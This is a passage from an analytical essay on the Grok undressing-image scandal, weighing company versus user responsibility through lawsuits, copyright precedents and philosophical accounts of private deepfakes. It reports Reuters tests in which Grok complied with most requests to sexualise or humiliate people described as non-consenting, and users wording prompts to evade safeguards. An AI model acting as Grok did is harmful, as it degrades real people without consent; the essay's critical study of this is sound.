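A bigger problem is that the CCDH's estimate of three million doesn't measure how many times Grok undressed a real person against her will. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH's definition included photorealistic pictures of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. It also couldn't tell who had consented.

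Accounts also differ on how the CCDH classified the images. Engadget reports that the CCDH used an AI tool, but South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* quotes a CCDH spokesperson describing the sample as "manually reviewed". Both could be true if people checked what the tool had selected.

The New York Times made a separate, more cautious estimate. It used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images that Grok had posted in the first week of January and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million over nine days, probably contained sexualised images of women. Like the CCDH's figure, this estimate doesn't show how many of the women were real or had agreed to the images.

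*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, contains some evidence about consent. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Of the mentions made in replies, 97.5% came from someone other than the author of the original post. This includes people who only asked Grok a question, so the share may have been different for undressing requests, but it is unlikely that most of the users were editing pictures of themselves. In a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made that week, only 6% showed recognisable public figures.

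Even if only one in ten of the CCDH's three million images showed a real person who had not agreed, that would be 300,000 images in 11 days. Conger and her colleagues report that MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is rough because a video takes more work than a picture, but Grok clearly did more than give existing forgers a new tool.

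### "Only according to user requests"

Musk replied to the criticism on January 14, writing that Grok obviously didn't make images on its own, but "only according to user requests", as quoted in TechRadar's *'It will refuse to produce anything illegal'*. He said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He added that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts had unexpected results, the company would fix the bug immediately.

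The first point is true, but a forger for hire also works only on request. A user's request for a picture shows that the user is responsible for it, but others may also be responsible.

The point about hacking is better, because if a user has to deceive a system to get a picture, the company has at least tried to prevent it. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* describes how Reuters tested how much deception Grok required after the new restrictions. In mid-January, nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They pretended the subjects were friends, colleagues or strangers who hadn't consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had also warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable,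 and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. In a second round at the end of the month, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, and Reuters couldn't tell whether the company had changed anything in between.

The reporters told Grok that the person in the photograph would object, so they didn't trick it into helping. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, which shows that refusing was technically possible. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results don't contradict Musk's claim that Grok refused illegal requests, which were a narrower category in many places. The results do show that Grok would help someone who said he meant to humiliate a colleague.

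### Who is suing whom

After the scandal, xAI joined Musk's rocket company SpaceX and is now called SpaceXSI. It has sued some of its own users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to Stanciuc's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026), this is thought to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over its own system's output. The company alleges that he broke its terms of service by using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into explicit ones, and that he worded his prompts to get around its safeguards. It also said it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026).

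If the allegations are true, the man deserves severe blame. But a victim who sued the company over the same pictures could also be right. Neither party's guilt lessens the other's, just as a bank robber is no less guilty because he had a getaway driver.

The company has also used its terms of service against people who complain about Grok's pictures. The influencer Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January over images of her. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026) records that xAI then sued her in Texas, claiming she had broken her agreement by suing in New York. Terms of service can settle where a user has to sue or what a user owes the company, but not what the company owes a woman in a photograph who has never used X, because she never agreed to them.

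Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has brought the clearest test of whether users alone are responsible for what Grok makes. Users had prompted Grok to make pictures of her in a bikini and a video of the lead-up to a sexual assault. On June 3, 2026, she sued at the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*). She wants damages, an acknowledgement that what happened was unlawful, and a court order to the company.

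Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026) describes the company's written defence, dated October 29. The company says it removed the images that broke its rules, including the video. It argues that the images it left up could not breach the lawmaker's privacy because sensible viewers would recognise them as "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible". One of its data protection arguments is that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts".

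Asato answers that the company "wants to have it both ways". She says it admits that it built the model, rewrote users' requests to add graphic details of its own, took images from across the internet and published the results from an account it controls, but also claims to be "a neutral bystander". The court has not ruled on either side's arguments.

If the plainly fictitious images did Asato no wrong, no one has to answer for them. (Whether an obvious fake can still wrong its subject is a separate question.) Only the argument about prompts puts the responsibility on users, and it is weaker than it sounds. The users chose the prompts, but the pictures harmed Asato, and a prompt may determine very little of what a picture looks like, as it did for the woman who asked for a harbour at dusk. If the company's software did add graphic details that a user had not asked for, the company's choices,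 rather than the user's, explain those details.

On March 26, 2026, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against the company in interim proceedings, banning the use of Grok to make or distribute sexual images by undressing Dutch residents without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok while the tool could still be used this way. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that the company had argued it couldn't stop all abuse and shouldn't be penalised for what malicious users did. The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines Grok nudification* adds that the judge accepted that X had taken some measures but found it unclear whether they worked.

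On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and related companies under their consumer protection laws. Virginia's complaint alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", as quoted in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Oregon's complaint says the companies lacked, among other things, adequate testing before release, filters on prompts and pictures, and outside evaluation. It adds that reports of suspected child exploitation from xAI and X rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The increase suggests that abuse rose, but it is ambiguous because a company that looks harder for abuse will also report more of it.

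The company replied that people who tried to make such material had broken its rules and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it now screens every prompt before making an image and checks every image afterwards. This is a good answer if the checks work. But it also means that the company can intervene in each request, which a pen maker can't do.

*Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that both states accuse the companies of misleading people about Grok's safety, and that Oregon also claims it was unlawful to offer Grok without adequate safeguards. Neither case has produced a ruling. Only Oregon's additional claim addresses the toolmaker's main moral responsibility, because the women in the pictures would have been no better off if the companies had made no promises and so misled nobody.

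### What Photoshop leaves to its user

Defenders of Grok can fairly point out that people made fake nudes with Photoshop for decades and hardly anyone blamed Adobe. The comparison works best for Photoshop without its newer AI features. How far the comparison excuses xAI depends on how much of the work each company leaves to the user.

Someone who wants a fake sexual image made in Photoshop needs the skill to make it or has to find someone who has that skill. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a board on the website 4chan where some people request fake sexual images of real people and others make them. Grok took over the second group's work, so its closest older counterpart is a retoucher who takes requests from strangers. We wouldn't excuse a retoucher because the customer had the idea. The people who decided which requests Grok would accept can be blamed too, though Grok itself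 can't be blamed the way a retoucher can.

A retoucher who undresses someone in a photograph by hand has to decide what every part of the picture will look like, whereas a Grok user can type five words and leave the rest to the model. This hardly reduces the user's blame, since he got the kind of picture he wanted. It can add to the company's blame, especially if its software makes the request more graphic. Salvaggio (2026) explains in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* that companies often rewrite prompts without telling users, either to improve the picture or to filter out illegal content.

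The main difference Salvaggio sees between Photoshop and Grok on X is that Grok posted its pictures directly to a social network, whereas Adobe doesn't publish what people make with Photoshop. The woman pictured and everyone reading the thread could see a fake as soon as Grok made it, so the user had no chance to reconsider and delete it before anyone saw it, as a Photoshop user could. This difference disappears in Grok's app, which shows the picture only to the person who asked for it. If xAI is also to blame for pictures made in the app, it must be for some other reason.

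The reason is that xAI could have refused the requests. Photoshop can't detect whether a user painting skin over a dress is a fashion photographer or a stalker. Grok receives the request in words, which sometimes include the motive. Salvaggio writes that a company can control the result by choosing the training data, giving the model standing instructions, and checking pictures before anyone sees them. X already labelled some of Grok's pictures as unsuitable for work and made viewers click to see them. Salvaggio points out that X could have used the same image recognition to withhold them.

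Even crude measures would probably have prevented a lot of the abuse. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that more than half of the requests it collected contained similar or repeated wording, so filtering a few phrases could have caught many of them. Determined users would have changed the wording, but the number of images fell sharply when X began charging for the feature, which suggests that many users weren't very determined. Some may have moved to the free app, so the drop on X probably overstates how many gave up.

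Filters also block innocent requests. A swimwear shop may have a model's permission to edit a new bikini onto her photograph, but the software can't verify that. DiResta and Szóka note that companies generally depend on reports to learn that a particular image of an adult is non-consensual. These limits are a reason to tolerate some mistakes in both directions, but not much of a reason to do nothing, because being undressed in front of strangers is a much greater harm than losing a way to try on clothes digitally. The company accepted this trade-off on January 14, when it stopped Grok's account from making any such edits.

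Advertising can show what a toolmaker wants people to do. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post promoting an undressing app to anyone who had ever wanted to see a neighbour or "a girl you know without clothes". Adobe sells Photoshop for editing pictures in general. Grok falls between the two. Its "Spicy" mode promised sexual content, but not necessarily of real people. Musk wrote on January 14 that the setting was meant to allow nudity only of imaginary adults, and X's own rules banned non-consensual sexual images. But when complaints grew, the company started charging for the editor instead of switching it off while it fixed the problem.

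### Video recorders, file sharing and internet service

For more than 40 years, American copyright law has dealt with makers of dual-use products, which serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because people were using its Betamax video recorder to tape programmes without permission. The Supreme Court ruled that selling the recorder didn't make Sony liable for its customers' infringement, because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later.

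*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned free file-sharing software that people used mostly to copy music and films illegally. The software had lawful uses, but the US Supreme Court held that this didn't protect a company that distributed a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". The companies that distributed the software had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had been sued for infringement. They earned more from advertising as use of the software grew, and they hadn't tried to filter out illegal copies. The Court added that a failure to filter would not be enough for liability without other evidence of intent.

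On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court went further in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who were sharing music illegally. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), they argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online for their fees while cutting off customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded them $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a provider isn't responsible for its customers' illegal copying unless it "intended that the provided service be used for infringement". To prove this, Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* explains, the record companies had to show that Cox either encouraged infringement or offered a service "tailored" to it, meaning one without substantial lawful uses. Knowing that some customers will infringe isn't enough. Patently-O's *Knowledge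 Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that seven justices joined this opinion and the other two agreed only with the result.

These rulings don't govern claims about privacy or consumer protection, and they have no force in London or Amsterdam. But they are a useful model for separating innocent toolmakers from guilty ones. An app whose seller invites customers to undress their neighbours fails both tests. The advertisement encourages the wrong, and it's hard to think of enough innocent customers to keep the app in business. (A few people might want to undress their own photographs, but the advertisement isn't addressed to them.)

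A general editor like Grok easily passes the tailoring test, since people also use it to restore old photographs and edit pictures of their pets. A case against the company would have to show that it encouraged users to undress real people. But Musk's picture of himself in a bikini was a joke, and he had consented to it, while "Spicy" mode makes no reference to real people. Neither the missing safeguards nor the company's knowledge of what users were doing would be enough by itself. If the company had only supplied the means, it would have a good chance of winning under these rules, as the gun manufacturers did against Mexico.

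But xAI did more than supply the means. It ran the computers that made each picture and the account that posted it. Sony no longer controlled the Betamax machines that people used to record at home, and Cox only carried its customers' data. A closer comparison would be Sony inviting people to phone in the title of a film, then copying it for them and showing it on a screen in the town square. A court would examine what Sony itself had done before considering the machines' other uses.

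It is unclear whether American law will treat Grok's pictures as the company's own. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from most liability for what their users post, but not for content they help develop, even "in part". DiResta and Szóka think Grok helps develop content when it generates an undressed image. Salvaggio agrees that the company acts as more than a host, but notes that some people want the protection to cover generative AI.

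The reason for the rule in *Sony* also applies poorly to Grok. In 1984, holding Sony liable for illegal recordings might have kept the video recorder from everyone who used it lawfully, because Sony couldn't disable one use and leave the others. xAI could stop Grok from undressing people and still let users make other edits to their photos.

The European Union now regulates the tool as well as its use. A ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, through an amendment that took effect in July. Banning an app that only undresses people is easy to justify because it hardly affects innocent users. A general image editor is a harder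 case because regulators have to decide how reliably it must refuse to undress people. The ban is too new to know how strict they will be.

### What makes the company responsible too

The users who asked Grok to undress strangers are to blame for it, and nothing about the company's conduct excuses them. Sole user responsibility also means that nobody else is to blame. Several facts that critics cite against xAI wouldn't refute that claim.

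Grok could make pictures that undressed real people, but so could Photoshop. The company behind Grok knew that some users would misuse it, and Adobe surely knew the same about Photoshop, though it couldn't tell which users they were. None of this refutes the claim that some people defeated Grok's safeguards. If a company had taken every reasonable precaution and a user spent a week inventing a prompt that got past them, it would be unfair to blame that company as much as one that granted the request at once. It would have to fix the gap when it found out, but it might have nothing to apologise for.

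The claim fails because xAI received plain requests to do something recognisably wrong, could have refused them with little loss to anyone else, and carried them out. The Reuters tests are good evidence for this because they show what Grok accepted and what its competitors refused. The claim fails for these reasons even when Grok made the pictures in private. The public posts were worse, since the company's own account displayed the pictures to the woman and everyone else. If Asato is right that xAI's software added graphic details, that would make its conduct worse still.

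On December 29 the company could perhaps have said that it had misjudged how people would use the new feature, although the warnings from May and August make that hard to believe. A week later it couldn't have said so, because the pictures were all over its own website. Each day it left the feature running was a new decision. By January 8 it had shown that it could restrict the feature overnight, and it chose to keep the feature for paying users.

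This argument applies to toolmakers who operate their tools. A developer that releases a model for people to download and run on their own computers never sees their requests and can't refuse them. DiResta and Szóka write that researchers had expected most images like these to come from such models. Users of these models bear much more of the responsibility for the individual pictures, and the developer has to answer mainly for releasing the model. That may be a serious responsibility, because the developer can't take the model back after learning what people do with it.

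## A private deepfake, a painting and a fantasy

The deepfakes that Grok posted were wrong if only because they humiliated women in front of strangers. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or voice recording of a person that someone has made or altered with machine learning. A man who makes a similar picture at home and never shows it to anyone humiliates nobody. If he still wrongs the woman in it, there must be another reason, which may be the medium. Most people wouldn't condemn him for imagining the same scene, and many would hesitate to condemn him for drawing it.

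### Öhman's dilemma

In 2020 Carl Öhman, who works on the ethics of information technology, described a case that leaves out all the ordinary harms. A woman posts pictures and videos of herself online. A man uses them to make a pornographic deepfake of her, knowing she would disapprove. The technology guarantees that she will never find out and that he can't show the video to anyone else. Öhman thinks most people would still say the man does something wrong, though he admits he has no data on this.

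He calls the resulting puzzle the pervert's dilemma. It consists of three claims that can't all be true:

1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without consent is wrong, even if nobody else ever sees it.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without consent is normally not wrong.
3. If nobody else can ever see the deepfake, nothing morally relevant separates it from the fantasy.

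Most people will want to reject the third claim, but the obvious reasons are weak. One is that a deepfake may take more effort than a fantasy, but effort doesn't make an elaborate fantasy wrong, and a deepfake that took one click would seem no better. Another is that a deepfake is a file that exists outside the man's head. Öhman replies that this matters only because people can share files, and his case rules out sharing.

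Öhman's own solution is to give up the first claim for the single video and keep it for the practice. He argues that the private deepfake, judged in isolation, is as permissible as the fantasy. But in his view the practice of making such videos helps to reduce women to sexual objects, and people can't put that out of their minds when they judge one video. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, cites a 2019 survey by the security company Deeptrace, which found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic and that 99% of those used women's faces. Öhman thinks fantasizing is not gendered in the same way.

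This resembles the argument that many imitations together can hurt an artist even though no single picture does. It gives a society a good reason to discourage the practice, but it is a weaker objection to the man himself, since his one hidden video adds nothing to the oppression of women. It also makes the verdict depend on what other men are doing. Öhman considers a man who draws realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen that day and then destroys them. As far as Öhman knows, this isn't a common way of oppressing women, so on his account the drawings are probably permissible, but they might not be if the habit were widespread.

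Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, raises a different objection by imagining that the person in the private video is a rich, white, heterosexual Western man. Kirkpatrick expects most people to say that the video wrongs him too, in which case gender can't be the whole explanation, though it may well explain why deepfakes of women are worse. People do seem to think a pornographic deepfake can injure a powerful man. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, a study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, found users asking for pornographic deepfakes of Vladimir Putin to demean him. But many of them also wanted the videos broadcast, so their posts are weak evidence about the private case. Thirty wanted to see him with other men, which suggests that ideas about gender and sexuality were part of the intended insult.

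Benn's complaint about Öhman is simpler. Öhman's account concerns women as a group, but the woman in the video has a grievance that other women don't have.

### What the woman in the picture can object to

She can object, among other things, to how the video shows her. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, de Ruiter (2021) proposes three tests for a deepfake: whether the person shown would object to it, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. De Ruiter gives most weight to the person's objection. Because people know each other by face and voice, she argues for a right to "digital self-representation". This right would forbid people to manipulate someone's recorded face or voice into hyper-realistic footage to which that person would object, but it wouldn't let anyone control everything that others say or draw.

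De Ruiter argues that consent doesn't always make a deepfake acceptable. She imagines an extremist politician whose team secretly orders a fake recording of him abusing a minority. He has agreed to it, and it is recognisably fake so that he can disown it, but the aim is to stir up ethnic tension and win votes. This recording is wrong only by the test of intent. Intent would be a poor main test for sexual deepfakes, however, because a man could say he meant the picture as a compliment. The New Statesman reported in February 2025 that the British government had moved away from an intent-based offence, partly because of the high burden of proof.

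The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argued in 2023 that the wrong in a deepfake lies in tampering with someone's social identity, which is roughly who she is to the people she deals with. People have an interest in managing their own relationships, and deliberately spreading a false impression of someone interferes with it. A malicious rumour does this too, but a realistic video is much harder to doubt because watching it feels like watching the event, so Story and Jenkins think spreading one is worse. They would consider a perfect three-dimensional simulation, like those in *Star Trek*, worse still. They see nothing wrong with a popular clip that puts Jim Carrey's face into a dull scene from *Spider-Man*, because it doesn't affect how anyone treats him.

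A video that nobody else sees doesn't affect her relationships with other people either. Story and Jenkins accept this and say it isn't obvious that the man in Öhman's case does anything inherently wrong. But they worry that the video may leak, or that he may start to treat her differently after watching it.

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, emphasise power. Users of a Reddit forum requested videos of particular actresses in particular sex acts as casually as "ordering toppings on a pizza". Some wanted videos of former girlfriends or acquaintances. Rini and Cohen call this virtual domination, because the maker can have a particular woman do whatever he likes in the video. Such domination doesn't require an audience, so it could explain what is wrong with a private video. But a man can also have her do whatever he likes in his imagination. Unless giving the fantasy an outward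 form makes a moral difference, the explanation implies that the fantasy is wrong too.

Benn's answer applies most directly to the private case. She argues that making pornography of someone requires that person's consent, whoever sees it. Consent to sex isn't consent to a picture of it, so a hidden camera in a holiday flat wrongs even a couple who were happy to sleep together. She also argues that a picture can be "of" someone in two ways. It can look like her, or it can come from her, as a photograph comes from the light that her body reflected. A blurred photograph of a woman's feet is still a photograph of her even if nobody could recognise them. But resemblance without any connection to her may not be enough to make a picture "of" her. Benn borrows Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that has never seen Winston Churchill and hasn't drawn him, even though its trail in the sand happens to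 look like him.

Altering a photograph doesn't normally break the connection. Photographers were combining negatives in the 1850s, and Victorian studios routinely slimmed their customers' waists. Today a phone can apply a filter before it takes the picture, so there may be no unaltered original. Benn accepts that the connection must break at some point, for example if someone takes a single pixel from a woman's photograph to set the skin colour in another picture. She also thinks a photograph can become pornography without any alteration. Someone who copies a woman's beach photograph to a hard-core website needs her consent, even though the only tool he has used is copy and paste.

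Her account also covers the pornographic performer whose body appears in a face-swapped video, whom the other accounts mostly overlook. The performer agreed to make the original film, not the altered one. Few viewers could identify the performer without the face, but the footage still comes from that person. Rini and Cohen quote a retired performer, Alia James, who thought the videos disrespected the performers as well as the actresses. A painter who works from imagination doesn't wrong anyone in this way.

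Benn explains less well why a picture needs consent and a fantasy doesn't. She relies on a comparison with sexual acts, which also need consent. But a sexual act involves the other person's body, whereas the man in Öhman's case needs only pictures that the woman has already published.

### Depicting someone and using her as raw material

Kirkpatrick tries to fill this gap. He starts from acts that wrong people without harming them. Someone who walks through your garden while you are away and damages nothing has still wronged you, because you have the authority to decide who may enter. Kirkpatrick thinks people have similar authority over their faces and voices, which computers can now use to generate new performances. A painter only depicts a woman, using their own interpretation and skill, while a deepfake program uses her features as raw material to make her appear to act. Kirkpatrick calls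 this use "algorithmic conscription".

Kirkpatrick uses this distinction to clear four people who use someone's image without asking: a customer who shows a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, a hobbyist who paints a celebrity in oils, an animator who caricatures a politician, and someone who fantasises over a yearbook picture. He considers the fantasy innocent because authority over one's image concerns acts that shared rules can govern, and private thoughts aren't such acts. He therefore rejects Öhman's third claim. He concedes that some people won't share his reaction to the private video, and offers his account to those who do.

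The accounts differ most over pictures made with older tools. Some of these verdicts are implications that their authors don't spell out.

| | A sexual drawing | A realistic photomontage | A deepfake | A deepfake nobody else sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Öhman | Wrong only if such drawings help to oppress women | The same test applies | Wrong as a practice | As permissible as a fantasy, taken alone |
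| de Ruiter | Outside the right she defends | Wrong if it is digital and she would object | Wrong if she would object | Probably still wrong |
| Story and Jenkins | Less serious, because easy to doubt | More serious | Most serious | Perhaps not wrong in itself |
| Rini and Cohen | Can do the same kinds of harm | Can do the same kinds of harm | Does them far more easily | Still a form of domination |
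| Benn | Probably needs consent if meant to be recognisable | Needs consent | Needs consent | Needs consent |
| Kirkpatrick | Permissible as depiction | Unclear | Wrong without permission | Wrong without permission |

Kirkpatrick draws the sharpest line between the tools, so his account is the best one to test. Suppose a man spends three months on an oil painting of a colleague having sex. He works from pictures on her Facebook page, and he is so skilful that the result looks like a photograph. Another man types a request, gets an identical image and prints it on canvas. Neither shows it to anyone. By Kirkpatrick's distinction, only the second man has wronged her. But if she found the canvas, it's hard to believe she would be relieved to learn that it was a painting. (The three months might alarm her more.)

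Kirkpatrick's example of an oil painting seems innocent partly because the painting isn't sexual. If a painting and a generated picture both showed the colleague in a winter coat, neither would seem to wrong her much, if at all. So sexual content changes the verdict, but a painted and a generated picture deserve about the same verdict when both are sexual or neither is. Kirkpatrick could insist that the generated portrait in the coat is a tiny wrong, like stepping on someone's lawn. That is consistent, but then authority over one's features doesn't explain why the sexual picture is so much more serious.

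A handmade montage raises a different problem for the theory. A man cuts his colleague's face out of a holiday photograph, using Photoshop without its AI features, and blends it by hand onto a performer's body. He relies on his own skill, as a painter does, and no program extracts information about her face. If the montage therefore counts as mere depiction, the theory permits a picture that contains an actual photograph of her and forbids a generated one that may contain no part of one. Kirkpatrick extends people's general authority over their image to voyeuristic filming and other abuses that need no AI, so he would probably avoid this result. But then the moral difference doesn't depend on the algorithm.

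Perhaps the use of a photograph makes the difference. But suppose the man describes his colleague to an image generator only in words, mentioning the scar on her chin and the grey streak in her hair, and corrects the result until it looks exactly like her. Her complaint seems just as strong as if he had used a photograph. Benn doesn't settle cases like this, though she says her argument can be extended to wholly synthetic pornography that is meant to make someone identifiable.

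Using someone's photograph isn't enough to give them the same complaint, either. Image generators learn from enormous numbers of photographs, and most of the people in them leave no recognisable trace in any one generated picture. Benn notes that if having a photograph in the training data were enough, all of them could object to any pornography the generator made. They may have a fair complaint against the developer for using their photographs, but the colleague objects that the man set out to make a sexual picture of her in particular and succeeded, which he could do with a generator, Photoshop or a brush.

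### A forged cheque and a copied performance

In one of Kirkpatrick's two further cases, a man owes another £50 and is about to write him a cheque. Before he can, the creditor steals his chequebook, forges a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. The creditor was owed the money, but he has made a decision that belonged to the debtor. Kirkpatrick adds that if the creditor had died before reaching the bank, he would still have wronged the debtor.

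In the other case, a pornographic actor has made a scene that anyone can watch. Somebody films a body double repeating it frame by frame, then uses machine learning to add the actor's face. The copy looks exactly like the original, so it gives viewers no false impression of what the actor has done and reveals nothing that wasn't already public. Story and Jenkins would struggle to explain what is wrong with it. Kirkpatrick argues that someone has forged a performance, as the creditor forged a cheque.

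This is a good argument that accuracy doesn't excuse a fake. But people could forge performances long before machine learning. The complaint would be the same if the double simply looked like the actor, with the help of make-up, and the film carried the actor's name. One of the court cases Kirkpatrick cites, *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), is of this kind. The singer Tom Waits won damages over a radio advertisement in which another singer imitated his voice, without any recording of Waits or any algorithm.

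The cheque also differs from a private deepfake because the forger steals a chequebook, which is wrong whatever he writes in it, and intends to present the cheque to a bank. Without the theft and the plan to use the cheque, he is a man who copies someone's signature onto scrap paper and puts it in a drawer. The owner of the signature might find this odd but would have little to complain about. If a private sexual deepfake wrongs the woman it depicts more than this, it must do so for some reason other than forgery.

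### Whether a label removes the wrong

Kirkpatrick uses the forgery comparison again to argue that a watermark doesn't help, since a forged signature is still a wrong even if the bank spots it. But the forger hoped the bank wouldn't spot it, whereas someone who watermarks a deepfake announces that it is fake. A watermarked deepfake is more like a cheque with "SPECIMEN" printed across it, which isn't meant to authorise anything. The watermark does remove one wrong, the false claim that the person really did what the picture shows.

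A label deals with deception but not with the person's objection to being shown that way, and De Ruiter's tests clearly separate the two. A man who passes a realistic sexual picture of a colleague round the office still humiliates her, even if "AI-generated" is printed along the bottom and nobody is deceived. The defence that Grok's pictures of Jess Asato were plainly fictitious is therefore incomplete at best.

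How much a label helps therefore depends on what the person minds. A man shown insulting his employer in a fake video mostly minds that people will think he said it, so a label that everyone sees removes most of his complaint. A woman shown in a fake sexual video may also mind that people will think it is real, but she has reason to object even if everyone knows the video is fake. A label on the private video is pointless, since the only viewer made it.

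### If everyone expects fakes

The philosopher Thomas Wells has argued that sexual deepfakes will hurt people much less once everyone expects such images to be fake. General suspicion would work like a label on every picture. It might even help people whose real intimate pictures leak, because they could plausibly say the pictures were fake.

Some of what victims say supports Wells. De Ruiter quotes several women who spoke to a journalist in 2019 about finding themselves in deepfake pornography. One, Amy, feared that "people might actually believe that was me". Kate said that a photoshopped image, unlike the video, is "a static picture and can be very obvious that it's not real". If nobody believed such videos any more, much of this fear would be groundless.

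But Kate also described "this panic that you have no control over how people use your image", and that panic doesn't depend on what viewers believe. Tina knew the video was fake but still found it "really weird and gross to see my face where it shouldn't be". In Mare's *Meme, myselfie and I*, De Mul, who wrote a dissertation on digital doubles, makes the same point about victims in general. They know that the video isn't real, but "it can still feel as if it's actually happening", especially because the images move.

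A deepfake may also harm the person it depicts when viewers know it is fake. Rini and Cohen retell a legend, which they think is almost certainly untrue, that Lyndon Johnson told an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. When the aide objected that nobody would believe it, Johnson said he only wanted to make the man deny it. They imagine the same rumour as a deepfake. Most viewers realise it is fake but laugh anyway, reporters keep hinting at it, and the politician eventually has to call a press conference. Rini and Cohen argue that forcing people to speak about something they would rather not discuss harms them as speakers, even if everyone accepts the denial.

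Wells's prediction is about what happens once people are used to deepfakes, so a few interviews from 2019, when deepfakes were new, can't refute it. The reaction to Grok is better evidence. Its pictures appeared under the name of a chatbot that everyone on X knew could make them, and women still found them degrading. Obscene drawings on lavatory walls also count against Wells. People know these drawings don't record real events, but after centuries of them, they still mind being the subject of one. Wells is probably right that expecting fakes will protect reputations, but a picture can degrade someone without harming their reputation.

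### What realism adds

A picture doesn't have to be realistic to wrong someone. A crude sexual cartoon of a woman wrongs her if a colleague passes it round the office. Realism doesn't wrong anyone by itself, or the portrait in the winter coat would be as bad as the sexual one. But it makes a sexual picture worse, because the woman will find a realistic picture harder to shrug off than a cartoon, and her colleagues will find it harder to forget.

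Realism also makes some harms more likely, and a few would be impossible without it. The clearest example is an experiment, cited by Rini and Cohen, in which people saw faked video of themselves cheating in a gambling game. They were willing to sign false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. A drawing would probably not have had this effect. Rini and Cohen fear that someone could use a series of slightly altered videos to make a victim distrust her own memory. The videos could harm her even if nobody else saw them.

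Realism matters in a similar way for the picture that a man keeps to himself. Outside Öhman's example, he can't guarantee that nobody will ever see it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that it gets out, because he loses his phone or someone hacks his account. (The figure is invented.) Over ten years the chance is

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6%

A realistic video could do her serious harm if it leaked. A clumsy pencil sketch would probably embarrass him more than her, and a fantasy exposes her to no such risk. By making the video, he exposes her to a risk she hasn't accepted, for a pleasure he could largely have had without it. That is enough to make nearly every real case wrong. Öhman's dilemma doesn't arise for these cases, because his third claim applies only to a video that can't leak.

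For the video that can't leak, the best reply to the third claim builds on what Kirkpatrick says about private thoughts. Fantasising about someone is permissible even though she might mind very much, because people can't fully choose their thoughts and a rule against some thoughts would be an intolerable intrusion. Neither reason applies to a video, since the man can easily decide not to make one and respecting her wishes would burden him little. So there is a morally relevant difference between the fantasy and the deepfake after all, but the same difference separates the fantasy from the painting.

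A diary is an awkward case for this reply. A man could refrain from writing down his fantasies about a neighbour, yet few people would say that a locked diary wrongs her. Perhaps it does, very slightly. A diary entry mostly records his thoughts, and a rough sketch does little more, whereas a realistic video presents her to any viewer in a way that has little to do with his thoughts. If so, the private wrong grows gradually with realism, from almost nothing to something that matters. It is uncertain how much it matters when nobody could ever find out, and people's reactions to such an artificial case aren't a reliable guide.

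Legislators don't have to wait for an answer, since nobody can meet Öhman's conditions. They could reasonably forbid making realistic sexual pictures of people without their consent, and allow private sketches and diaries because these put their subjects at so little risk. The only good reason to exempt the man with the oil painting would be that there are so few people like him.

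## Fake political video and the trust placed in recordings

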